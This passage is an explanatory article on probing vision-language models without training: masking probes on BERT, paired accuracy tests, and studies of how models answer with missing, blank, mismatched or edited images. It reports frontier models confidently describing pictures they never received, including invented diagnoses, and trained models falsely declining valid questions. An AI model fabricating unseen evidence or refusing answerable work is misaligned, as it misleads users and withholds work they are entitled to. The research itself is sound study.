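# Parameter-free probing of multimodal models and what it shows about their reasoning limits

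## What is a parameter-free probe?

A parameter-free probe tests a finished AI model without training the model or any measuring device attached to it. The tester changes the input and compares the results, for example by asking the same question with and without its picture, or with and without a fact that would help. Researchers run these comparisons on models that take both images and text, mostly to find out whether an answer came from the picture or from somewhere else. The tests are cheap, and much of their appeal is that they also work on commercial models that outsiders can reach only by sending a question and reading the reply.

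The models concerned are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. LLaVA, an openly available VLM, shows the usual construction, and *Augmenting Orbital Debris Identification with Neo4j-Enabled Graph-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* sets it out step by step. The system first cuts the image into small patches of a fixed size. A vision encoder, in LLaVA's case a network named CLIP, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that captures features such as shape and texture. A projection then converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for its own words. If $v_i$ is the vector for patch $i$, the projection computes $v_iW + b$, where the matrix $W$ and the offset $b$ are values learned in training. The projected patches and the words of the question form a single sequence, with the image in front of the text, as *Cross modal Information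 Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes, and the language model writes its answer from that sequence. Some VLMs have a more elaborate connector than a plain projection, such as the Q-former in BLIP-2, but these too leave the answering to the language model, according to the survey by Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Can VLMs Actually See and Read?*

The language model in this arrangement has usually been trained on text before it is adapted to take images, so it starts with that knowledge. Nothing in the design forces it to use the image vectors at the front of the sequence. Jeong and Song, in *Understanding the Visual Projection Space of Multimodal LLMs*, call it an open question whether the projected visual input only adds context or steers what the model writes.

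The prompt is everything the tester sends: instructions, question, pictures and any added material. A condition is one version of the prompt in a comparison, so "picture present" and "picture removed" are two conditions. The language prior is what the model expects from text and training alone, before it uses the picture. In an example from a survey by Sim and colleagues, a VLM is asked for the colour of the banana in a photograph. "Yellow" will usually be right whether or not the model used the photograph. A photograph of a green banana can show the difference, because a model relying on the language prior would still answer "yellow". The survey also mentions a 2021 counting test in which an early model answered "two" 51% of the time, which would raise its score on any test where pairs are common.

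### Perturbed Masking and the problem with trained probes

The term comes from work on text-only models. *Perturbed Masking* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced a "parameter-free probing technique" to avoid a problem with the usual way of studying BERT, a language model from 2018. BERT learned by guessing hidden tokens (words and pieces of words) in 3.3 billion tokens of English, and nobody taught it grammar. To find out whether it had learned some anyway, researchers usually trained a probe, a small classifier that takes BERT's internal vectors and learns from labelled examples to predict, for instance, which word depends on which. If the classifier did well, they concluded that BERT had learned that aspect of grammar.

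Hewitt and Liang pointed out in 2019 that a high score may mean only that the classifier has learned grammar, because it has parameters of its own and learns from the labelled examples. They proposed control tasks as a check. Wu and colleagues went further and probed without a classifier.

Their method reuses BERT's own training exercise. Take the words "social media transitions on Capitol Hill", part of a sentence that they analysed. Hide "transitions" behind a mask symbol, run the sentence through BERT, and record the vector at that position, from which BERT would guess the missing word. Then hide "media" as well, run the sentence again, and record the vector at the same position. If the vector has moved a long way, "media" mattered to the guess. In general, the impact of a word $x_j$ on the prediction of another word $x_i$ is

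$$f(x_i, x_j) = d\big(H(x \setminus \{x_i\})_i,\; H(x \setminus \{x_i, x_j\})_i\big)$$

where $x \setminus \{\dots\}$ is the sentence with the words in braces masked, $H(\cdot)_i$ is BERT's vector at position $i$, and $d$ measures how far apart two vectors are.

Wu and colleagues tried two versions of $d$. The first, Dist, is the straight-line distance between the vectors. The second, Prob, converts each vector into probabilities over BERT's vocabulary and takes the drop in the probability of the original word. To use invented figures, if BERT gives "transitions" a probability of 0.30 when only that word is hidden and 0.05 when "media" is hidden too, the impact of "media" is 0.25.

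Both "media" and "on" are next to "transitions", so they should have about the same impact in a model that is insensitive to grammar. In BERT, "media" had a far greater impact than "on". This fits the grammar, since "media" is in the same noun phrase as "transitions" and "on" starts a new phrase.

To test the probe on more than a single example, Wu and colleagues computed the impact for every pair of words in each of a large set of sentences, then fed the resulting tables to a standard algorithm that builds grammatical trees. On 1,000 English sentences, their best version attached 41.7% of words to the correct head, the word on which each one grammatically depends. The same procedure on a copy of BERT with random weights scored 10.2%, so much of the accuracy comes from what BERT learned, not just from the algorithm. But a rule that attaches every word to the next one scores 35.0%, and Wu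 and colleagues acknowledge that the relations they recovered were mostly simple and local. When they applied the probe to the structure of whole documents, it scored 34.2%, below the 41.5% achieved by a similarly crude rule.

Their reviewers found this underwhelming. Wu and colleagues replied, in part, that BERT need not organise language the way a particular school of linguists does. In "on Sunday", for example, the probe picked "on" as the head where the official annotation picks "Sunday", but another respected annotation scheme also picks "on". When the direction of the links is ignored, the probe scores 52.1% and the next-word rule 39.9%, a much wider margin. Wu and colleagues also tried the trees in a separate system that classifies the sentiment of reviews. The trees did about as well as those from a purpose-built parser, but both barely improved on a version that used only the distance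 between words (75.99% against 75.23% on laptop reviews, 81.21% against 81.12% on restaurant reviews), so the test is weak evidence that BERT's own syntax is useful.

Any parameter-free probe gives a lower bound on the structure a model contains. BERT contains at least as much structure as the probe recovers, and a better method might recover more. A trained probe can overestimate what the model contains by attributing to it something the classifier learned.

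### Training something and looking inside are separate choices

A probe is parameter-free if the tester trains nothing, whether or not the tester reads the model's internal vectors. Discussions of probing often merge what the tester trains with what the tester reads. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023), a survey, divides probing into prompt-based and feature-based methods, and its examples of feature-based methods include classifiers trained on internal vectors. Perturbed Masking doesn't fit well into either category, because it trains nothing but its better version reads internal vectors. Probes can instead be sorted into four cases by whether they train anything and whether they read internal vectors.

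| | Tester reads only outputs | Tester reads internal vectors |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester trains nothing** | Fill-in-the-blank questions; most probes of VLMs | Perturbed Masking with Dist |
| **Tester trains something** | Learned prompts | Trained probes |

What a probe reads from the model can change the finding. Dist and Prob used the same model, masks and tree-building algorithm. On the 1,000 sentences, Dist reached 41.7%, while Prob, which uses only the model's output probabilities, reached 34.1%, just short of the next-word rule. A tester with access only to outputs would have concluded that BERT captured sentence structure no better than that rule. Testers of closed commercial models often get only the finished answer, without even the probabilities.

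Fill-in-the-blank questions are the simplest way to probe a model using only its output, without training anything. *KnowledgeVIS* (2024) recounts how Petroni and colleagues gave BERT the sentence "The capital of France is _" and took the completion, "Paris", as evidence that BERT stores the fact. They regarded the result as a lower bound on the facts BERT stores, since a model that fails with one wording may succeed with another. Other researchers then looked for better wordings by mining text or paraphrasing. AutoPrompt searched automatically for the tokens that worked best, and later work replaced words with "soft prompts", strings of numbers in the format that the model uses internally for words.

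A soft prompt has parameters, so a researcher who fits them to known facts is training again. Hewitt and Liang's worry then applies to the prompt, which may have learned regularities in the facts that the model never had. AutoPrompt is a borderline case because it leaves the model's weights unchanged but still tunes the wording of the question to get the right answer. A wording that a person writes in advance and doesn't change avoids this problem.

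Prompt tuning, which has a confusingly similar name, also learns prompts, but its purpose is to make a model better at a task. *M2PT* (2024), for instance, learns visual and textual prompts for a VLM while tuning 0.09% of its parameters. A VLM's accuracy after prompt tuning is evidence about the tuned system, not about what the original model could do with an ordinary question.

In the last of the four cases, the tester trains a classifier and looks inside the model. In *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, Yu and Lee (2025) train linear classifiers on the activations of VLMs to predict fine-grained visual categories, and compare what the classifiers recover under different prompts. Parameter-free probes can also vary the input, but Yu and Lee's results depend on the classifiers' extra parameters, which a comparison of the model's answers does not use.

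Most of the multimodal work discussed below falls in the first cell of the table. It uses behavioural probes, in which researchers vary the inputs to a fixed model and look only at its answers. *What is the limitation of multimodal LLMs?* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2023, *Information Processing & Management*) was an early use of prompt probing on multimodal models.

Other researchers have adapted masking to pictures more directly. Sim and colleagues describe MM-SHAP, which hides many random combinations of text and image tokens and records how the model's output probabilities change. It then estimates how much each kind of input contributes, using a formula from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. A second measure, the Perceptual Score, shuffles one kind of input across the test items, so a question might be paired with another question's picture. A large fall in accuracy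 means that the model was relying on the shuffled input. Both measures are calculated from the model's outputs, without an added classifier.

### What a difference between two conditions shows

To measure the value of pictures with a paired difference, the tester gives one fixed model the same items in two conditions, changes a single feature of the input between them, and compares the results for each item. Sim and colleagues warn against comparing a VLM with a separate text-only model instead. The two models can differ in size, and the layer that connects the vision encoder adds trainable parameters, which may raise the score even when the visual input is irrelevant to the task. Using one fixed model avoids this problem.

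Suppose a tester asks a VLM 100 questions about photographs, then repeats them with the photographs blurred. The model gets 70 right with the sharp photographs and 60 with the blurred ones. The following table breaks down those totals.

| | Right when blurred | Wrong when blurred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when sharp** | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| **Wrong when sharp** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

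With blurring, the model's result changed on 34 items. It went from right to wrong on 22 and from wrong to right on 12, a net loss of 10 points. The other 66 items had the same result both times, so they don't show whether blurring helps or hurts.

McNemar's test, the standard test for paired results of this sort, works with the 34. If blurring made no difference on balance, each item that changed would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. Losses and gains would then come to about 17 each, and the difference between them would vary around zero with a variance equal to the number of tosses, 34. The test statistic is the square of the observed difference divided by that variance:

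$$\frac{(22-12)^2}{22+12} = \frac{100}{34} \approx 2.94$$

The statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and this one does not. The data are therefore compatible with a blur that has no net effect, even though a drop from 70 to 60 looks substantial.

The test result depends heavily on how many items the model lost and gained, which accuracy alone doesn't show. If the model had lost 12 items and gained 2, the totals could still have been 70 and 60, but the statistic would have been $100/14 \approx 7.14$, well above the threshold. The result also depends on the number of questions. With 1,000 questions and the same proportions (220 losses and 120 gains), the statistic would be about 29.4. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers can't calculate the statistic unless the paper also publishes the results for each item.

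A statistic below the threshold does not prove that blurring is harmless. Blurring may hurt some items and help others, for instance by removing a misleading detail, so that the two effects partly cancel. The model's answers may also vary by chance, because many VLMs choose their words with some randomness. An item can then switch between right and wrong even when the input stays the same. Running the model twice on the sharp photographs shows how many items switch this way.

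If the difference is large and clearly beyond chance, the tester may conclude that the changed feature affected the answers. This causal claim is fairly secure because the tester set the feature deliberately and held the model and the items constant, but it requires that nothing else changed. If the tester also reworded the question for the blurred condition, the new wording could explain the difference. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan found in *Promptception* that minor changes in phrasing and structure moved accuracy by up to 15% for certain prompts and models. The claim also covers only the models, items and kind of change tested, so a stronger blur, or the same blur on a newer model, could have a different effect.

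The difference can have more than one cause. The vision encoder may have lost the small print on a sign, or the print may have survived but the blurred picture was so unlike anything in training that the language model fell back on its language prior. Both explanations predict the same gains and losses, but further conditions can help distinguish them. If the tester types the sign's words into the prompt and accuracy recovers, the first explanation becomes more likely, though the added text may have helped for some other reason.

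*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested 13 proprietary and open-source multimodal models, supplying evidence either as text or as an image of that text. It documented shifts in whether the models rely on the text or the image and identified several contributing factors but, by its own account, did not fully explain the mechanism.

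## Does the model need the picture to answer?

In the simplest visual probe, testers ask the model a question with its picture and then again without it. If the model is right both times, it didn't need the picture for that question. Testers withhold the picture in three ways, and each leaves the model with different information.

Researchers can remove the picture and send only the text, so the language model receives no image vectors even though the text mentions a picture. They can blank the picture by sending a black rectangle or random noise, so that image vectors fill their usual places in the sequence but carry no information about the question. Or they can replace it with a real picture of something else. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), for instance, compares related pictures with unrelated ones and with blanks or noise. A reliable model would request a missing picture, report a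 blank one, and point out when a picture doesn't fit the question. Recognizing a mismatch is probably the hardest of these, because the model has to compare the picture with the question.

The result depends on what replaces the original picture. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an openly available VLM, answered as if the picture supported the question 73.9% of the time with black images, 37.5% with wrong pictures from the same field (a different chest X-ray, say) and 23.7% with pictures from another field. Scoring explains some of the gap, because the model got credit for accurately describing a wrong picture, and there is little to describe in a black image.

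Researchers have known for about a decade that the wording of a question can reveal its answer. The blog post *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026) reports that in early sets of visual questions, "tennis" was often the right answer to questions beginning "What sport is". A 2017 system that ignored the pictures scored 67% on yes/no questions and 27% on open-ended ones. Later benchmark makers tried to exclude such questions. MMStar (2024) consists of questions chosen because they seemed to need the picture. MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, leaves out questions that text-only models could answer.

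### Answers about missing pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on much stronger models. They call an answer a mirage if it describes, with no sign of doubt, a picture the model never received. They use "hallucination" for a wrong detail about an input the model did receive.

The mirage rate and no-image accuracy are easy to confuse. The mirage rate is how often a model answers without any sign of doubt when the picture is missing. No-image accuracy is how often its answers without the picture are correct. A model that confidently makes things up has a high mirage rate, but its no-image accuracy may be no better than chance.

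To measure the mirage rate, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions about pictures, with ten in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, paintings, circuit diagrams and licence plates. They sent the questions without pictures and usually without any other text. If a question also made sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 then judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty, and answers that did neither counted as mirages.

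Every frontier model tested, including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had an average mirage rate above 60% across the categories. The answers were often specific. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with supporting anatomical detail. Gemini-3-Pro reported the number on a Texas licence plate and a count of 98 people in a crowd.

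In a separate test, the researchers asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart trace, a pathology slide and a photograph of a mole, 200 times each. They told the model that one image was attached, but never supplied any. "Normal" was among the common answers, but more answers overall named a disease, including heart attack and melanoma.

Wording strongly affected the mirage rate. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to rely on "the visual evidence in the data", the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. The models reported a missing picture more often in their ordinary chat interfaces, but adding a line that claimed something was attached largely removed that advantage. The 60% figure therefore applies to questions sent directly through the API without further instructions.

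The automated judge may also overcount. It counts an answer as a mirage if the answer expresses no doubt, so even a one-word answer such as "Mars" counts, though it describes nothing. Ahmed and colleagues gave the same judging instructions to a smaller model and compared its verdicts with human labels on 420 answers to questions with blank or wrong pictures. This judge caught 96% of the mirages, but only 48% of the answers it flagged were mirages according to the human labels. It often flagged answers even when the model had pointed out that the picture was unrelated. Phantom-0 sends no picture, so this mistake can't arise there, and the overcount is probably smaller.

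Models do not always make up the contents of a missing picture. In *Seeing Is Solving*, each model tried every visual mathematics problem three times with its figure and three times without. The models overwhelmingly refused to answer when the figure was missing. A mathematics problem may be obviously incomplete without its figure, whereas "What language is the newspaper written in?" reads like a complete question.

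It is unclear whether mirages become more common as models improve. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* argues that they do, because a model that knows more can guess more. It gives rates of 43% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for GPT-5.1, but University of Virginia's *mirage lesson plan*, also a secondary source, puts GPT-5.1 at 81%. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests with blank and wrong pictures, the rate fell with size in the Qwen2.5-VL family, from 45.0% at 7 billion parameters to 28.1% at 72 billion.

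### Benchmark scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues next tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Pro on six benchmarks, using the same prompts with and without the pictures. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover general subjects, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine more broadly. Without the pictures, each model kept 70–80% of its normal accuracy on average. The average share kept on individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top.

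These prompts gave the models little room to object that the picture was missing. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, they required the model to select exactly one answer. The results therefore show how well the models answer when they have to, but are poor evidence of whether they would have noticed a missing picture. The prompts also named the benchmark. Asadi and colleagues found that adding the name raised Gemini-3-Pro's no-image accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, and they suspect that models have learned the patterns of public benchmarks from their training data.

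According to Asadi and colleagues, every model's accuracy without pictures was greater than the gain from adding them, on every benchmark. Their counts don't all support this. Gemini-3-Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without pictures, or 37.9%, and scored 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points. On MicroVQA it scored 32.1% without pictures and 68.8% with them, a gain of 36.7 points. The counts come from a later part of the study, and a different run or prompt could explain the mismatch.

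### The mirage score and guessing

Asadi and colleagues summarise these results with a mirage score, which is no-image accuracy divided by normal accuracy. Suppose that a model scores 80% on a yes/no test with its pictures and 60% without them. Its mirage score is 60/80, or 0.75, as if three quarters of its performance had nothing to do with the pictures. But tossing a coin would score 50%. The model is 30 points above that level with pictures and 10 points above it without them, and 10/30 is only 0.33. In general, if $c$ is the accuracy from guessing, the corrected score is

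$$\frac{a_{\text{no image}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy in each condition.

The correction can change how benchmarks compare. A second invented test has five options per question, and the model scores 80% with pictures and 40% without. Guessing would score 20%, so the corrected score is 20/60, or 0.33 again. The uncorrected scores are 0.75 for the yes/no test and 0.50 for this one, which makes the yes/no test look much easier to answer without pictures, even though the two tests differ only in the score expected from guessing.

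In the published comparison, Asadi and colleagues used a version of VQA-RAD that has only yes/no questions, while MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM offer up to five options and MMMU-Pro four. Some of the apparent weakness of medical benchmarks could come from the yes/no format. The format also makes no-image accuracy almost certain to exceed the gain from pictures. Random guessing without the pictures already scores 50% on average, so the pictures can add at most 50 points, however well the model uses them.

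Poor vision can also raise the mirage score. A model that scores 60% on a yes/no test with pictures and 50% without them gets a mirage score of 0.83, even though 50% is no better than guessing.

The counts for GPT-5.1 allow the correction on three of the benchmarks.

| | Accuracy without pictures | Accuracy with pictures | Mirage score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MicroVQA** | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
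| **MedXpertQA-MM** | 43.9% | 65.5% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| **MMMU-Pro** | 47.9% | 76.0% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

The corrected scores are lower but still substantial. Without pictures, GPT-5.1 got far more questions right than random guessing would, even on MMMU-Pro, which excludes questions that earlier text-only models could answer. The correction assumes every option is equally likely to be right. If "yes" or option B is right more often than the others, $c$ should be the score from always choosing that answer.

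### Telling the model that the picture is missing

The prompts behind these scores didn't mention that the picture was missing. For GPT-5.1, Asadi and colleagues compared them with a second kind, which added that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked the model for its best guess and a reason.

With the silent prompt, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of 1,042 questions correctly on MicroVQA, 877 of 2,000 on MedXpertQA-MM and 829 of 1,730 on MMMU-Pro. Its accuracy fell on all three when the prompt stated that the picture was missing. GPT-5.1 did better with the silent prompt in 23 of the 30 MMMU-Pro subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. McNemar's test on the 28 subjects where accuracy differed gives $(23-5)^2/28 \approx 11.6$, well above the threshold of 3.84. The direction of the change is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the subject count does not measure the size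 of the change.

Asadi and colleagues infer that the model works in two ways. When it is told to guess, they argue, it reasons cautiously from the information in the question. Without that instruction, it behaves as if a picture exists and draws on hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when guessing.

A simpler explanation is that the instruction made the model more cautious. GPT-5.1 may have declined more questions, which would count as wrong answers, or chosen safer options. An instruction can change a model's caution greatly without any second mechanism. Without changing the weights of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Ahmed and colleagues raised its mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures from 44.7% to 89.9% by telling it to answer directly, and lowered the rate to 7.0% by telling it to abstain if the picture didn't support the question.

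The comparison can't separate the two explanations because the second prompt changed several things at once. It included a notice that the picture was missing, an invitation to guess and a request for a written reason. It also came after an instruction to answer from the image, so the model received conflicting instructions. A better experiment would vary these elements separately and compare accuracy only on questions where the model chose an option under both prompts. If the difference disappeared, refusals would explain it. If it remained, the prompt must have changed which options the model chose. A tester could then ask the model to imagine the most likely picture before answering, to see whether that restores the lost accuracy.

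Asadi and colleagues accept that they have not identified the internal mechanism. *Mirage Probes* (2026) looks for signs of mirages in models' internal activations. The result matters to benchmark makers whichever explanation is right. Some, including MicroVQA's, looked for questions that don't need a picture by asking a model to guess. This method will miss questions that the same model can answer only when the prompt doesn't mention that the picture is missing.

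### What high no-image accuracy shows

High accuracy without the images is strong evidence that a set of questions is a poor test of vision, because a model can score well on it without using the images.

Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test set, this "super-guesser" beat all the frontier vision-language models tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The original Qwen model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have already seen the test questions.

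The super-guesser learned from the benchmark's own training questions, so this was not a parameter-free probe. It also had an advantage over the radiologists, who hadn't studied 100,000 examples of how the questions were written. But the training doesn't undermine the conclusion about ReXVQA, because the model could only have learned from the words, and that was enough to beat people who could see the X-rays. The experiment doesn't show how GPT-5.1 or any other VLM uses an X-ray when it has one.

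A model that can infer an answer from the question may still use the picture when it is available, so high no-image accuracy doesn't show that the model ignores pictures in general. In the earlier banana example, a VLM could answer "yellow" with no photograph but might still answer "green" when shown a photograph of a green banana.

The gains from pictures also show that the models use them at least some of the time. GPT-5.1 scored 28 points higher on MMMU-Pro with pictures than without. Asadi and colleagues say they do not claim that models never use images. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* likewise treats the results as a judgment of the benchmarks rather than of the models' ability to see.

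How much a picture helps depends heavily on the subject. Ahmed and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 4,751 questions with and without pictures. The following table gives average accuracy for three of the ten question sources.

| | Accuracy without pictures | Accuracy with pictures |
|---|---|---|
| **DocVQA (scanned documents)** | 12% | 89% |
| **ReXVQA (chest X-rays)** | 61% | 74% |
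| **MicroVQA (microscopy)** | 57% | 60% |

The models clearly needed the documents to answer questions about them. They seem to have gained almost nothing from the microscope images, which could mean that the answers could be worked out from the questions alone, that the models couldn't interpret the images, or both.

These are the newest commercial models in these experiments, but the data on them are rough, and Ahmed and colleagues describe the test as exploratory. GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 78.9% of the questions without pictures and 38.4% of those with pictures, so its results are based on only 805 questions. A limit on response length also cut off some answers. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the mirage experiments on models released since mid-2026.

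### Removing questions that models can answer without pictures

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a way to repair existing benchmarks. The tester first runs all the models being compared on the questions without the pictures, and removes each question that at least one model answers correctly. The tester then compares the models on the remaining questions, with the pictures included.

Using GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, the filtering method removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks, leaving 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro.

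Luck could account for much of this. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. With four options, the figure is 58%, and it rises with each model added. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to their five models and found that it flagged 61.0% of multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 69.9% they would expect from random guessing. On open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, it flagged 17.5%.

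B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the picture, so in many of them the most plausible answer is wrong. A model that still relies on the text can therefore score below chance. With pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, which would have been very unlikely if it hadn't used the pictures. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, the three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2%, about what random guessing among five options would give. The filter can't show whether the models failed to read those microscope images or the questions themselves are faulty.

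Asadi and colleagues also report that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Gemini-2.5-Pro overtook GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro by 1.1 points, or about 5 questions out of 428. GPT-5.1 overtook Gemini-2.5-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM by 2 points, or about 10 questions out of 514. Margins this narrow could easily be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues also warn that scores after cleaning are only relative. A tester who wants to add another model has to clean the benchmark again, which produces a different test.

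### Training models to decline

B-Clean changes the test but not the model. Ahmed and colleagues tried to change the model with a method called TIDE, which trains it to decline to answer when the picture is blank or wrong.

They trace mirages to the way that VLMs learn. Training usually rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the picture and $A$ the answer. In theory, the best model that ignores pictures falls short of the best model that uses them by

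$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about the answer and $I$ is the information that the picture adds once the question is known. If most answers are predictable from the question, the difference is small, and training barely favours the model that looks. The training data also contain no blank or mismatched pictures, so the model never learns how to respond to one.

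TIDE first adjusts the projection so that a question matches its own picture better than other pictures. It then trains small additions to the language model on 3,000 questions, each in four versions. One version has the right picture and the right answer. The other three replace the picture with a black image, a wrong picture from the same field or a picture from another field, and teach the model to say that it can't answer.

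Ahmed and colleagues ran this training 15 times on ten openly available models and tested each result on 1,000 new questions. The share of mirages on blank and wrong pictures fell in every run. It ranged from 45.0% to 88.2% before training and from 2.9% to 18.1% after. The improvement carried over to MMStar, where the share of mirages fell from 38.0% to 5.2% in the model they tested and accuracy hardly changed.

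Including wrong pictures in training was essential. In a smaller set of tests on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on only the right pictures raised the mirage rate from 44.7% to 96.4%, which fits the paper's account of the cause. Adding black images taught the model to decline those, but it still produced mirages for 91.6% of wrong pictures from the same field. Training it to refuse unanswerable text questions left the overall rate at 77.3%.

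The main drawback is false abstention, in which the model declines to answer a question even though it has the right picture. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the false abstention rate rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The rates in individual runs ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%, and the runs with the fewest mirages had the most false abstentions. The trade-off was worse for InternVL3-8B, another open model. One run cut its mirage rate to 2.9%, but the model declined 44.3% of valid questions and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

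Across the four runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages almost disappeared for black images but fell only from 37.5% to 24.4% for wrong pictures from the same field. A hospital system that attached the wrong patient's X-ray would give the model this kind of picture.

Simply instructing the model to abstain requires no training, but in the smaller tests it did somewhat worse than one of the trained versions, with 7.0% mirages and 38.0% false abstentions, against 6.0% and 29.2%. Ahmed and colleagues also adjusted that version after training to make it less likely to begin a refusal, which cut false abstentions to 10.0% but raised mirages to 10.3%.

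## When picture, text and prior knowledge conflict, which does the model follow?

Taking a picture away shows whether a model can answer without it, but not how the model answers when it has both the picture and other sources. Suppose a tester shows a VLM a photograph of an ordinary dog, with a caption saying the dog has four legs, and asks how many legs it has. The right answer can't show which source the model used, because the photograph, the caption and general knowledge all support "four". To find out, the tester has to make the sources disagree.

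Four versions of one item are enough to test whether a model follows the picture, the text or its prior knowledge. The tester takes an ordinary photograph of a dog and an edited one in which the dog has five legs, and pairs each photograph once with a true caption and once with a false one.

| Version | Picture | Text | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usual picture, true text** | four | four | four |
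| **Usual picture, false text** | four | five | four |
| **Altered picture, true text** | five | five | four |
| **Altered picture, false text** | five | four | four |

Each column gives the answers of a model that relies on that source alone. A model that relies on the picture answers four, four, five, five. With the text, the answers are four, five, five, four, and with prior knowledge they are always four. A model could also combine sources. For example, four, four, five, four would fit a model that chooses the answer supported by at least two sources.

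The altered picture with false text is the hardest test of vision, but an answer of "four" doesn't show whether the model followed the text or its prior knowledge, because both support that answer. To distinguish them, the tester needs the other versions or a caption claiming six legs, so that the picture, text and prior knowledge each support a different answer. An answer that none of them supports suggests that the model miscounted.

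### Picture against prior knowledge

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested models on pictures that contradict prior knowledge, with no accompanying text beyond the question. They edited pictures of familiar things to change a well-known number: dogs with five legs, an Adidas-style logo with four stripes, flags with an extra star, game boards with a missing row. They also altered optical illusions so that the famous answer became wrong, and drew grids of dots in which one cell broke the pattern. The counting questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", whereas earlier tests had often put the misleading claim in the question itself.

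Vo and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five models answered every question about the unedited pictures correctly. On the main test their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers were the wrong answer the researchers had predicted, usually the familiar number. The yes/no questions about illusions, on which the models did about as well as chance, raise the average accuracy, which is 11.4% without them. On pictures of animals with an extra leg, accuracy averaged 2.1%.

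The perfect score on unedited pictures shows that the models recognised the subjects, but they could have got that score from prior knowledge without being able to count legs. The failures could therefore mean that the models saw the fifth leg and prior knowledge overrode it, or that they couldn't count reliably and fell back on what they knew.

Random miscounting would produce a spread of wrong numbers, but the VLMs gave the familiar number three times out of four. A probe that Vo and colleagues trained on the output of vision encoders recovered the leg count 95.26% of the time, so the information was present in at least the encoders they examined. Printing the subject's name on the picture lowered the VLMs' accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, although what had to be counted hadn't changed.

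On the other hand, removing the background raised accuracy by only 21.09 points, to 38.14%, while the share of answers that were wrong in the way the prior predicted fell by 40.58 points. Many answers that stopped following the prior must have become wrong in some other way, which suggests that the models count poorly. Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, which were trained specifically to count, averaged 36.02%. People also made mistakes, with accuracy ranging from about 45% to 96% under a time limit.

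Expectations can also come from the picture itself. The dot grids were new, so the models had no facts about them to recall, yet 43.45% of their answers fitted the surrounding cells instead of the odd one.

Accuracy rose to about 40% as models used more reasoning tokens, then declined. This is only a correlation, and models may use the most tokens on the hardest pictures. Giving o4-mini tools to crop and zoom raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, and it used them on 29.66% of questions. Vo and colleagues report similar failures in the 2025 models GPT-5 and Grok-4. Among the open Pixtral and Qwen2.5-VL models, the larger ones followed prior knowledge more often than the smaller ones.

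### Picture against text

In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran an early test of whether models follow pictures or text, using ten models of the GPT-4o generation. They paired each of 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages with three kinds of text: matching text that supported the right answer, corrupted text that supported a wrong one, and irrelevant text. A sentence before the text warned the model that the text might contain errors.

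To see which source a model preferred, they first asked for an answer from the picture alone and from the text alone. They kept the items on which those two answers differed, then supplied both sources together. If $p_{\text{text}}$ is the share of combined answers that match the text-only answer and $p_{\text{image}}$ the share that match the picture-only answer, the text preference ratio is

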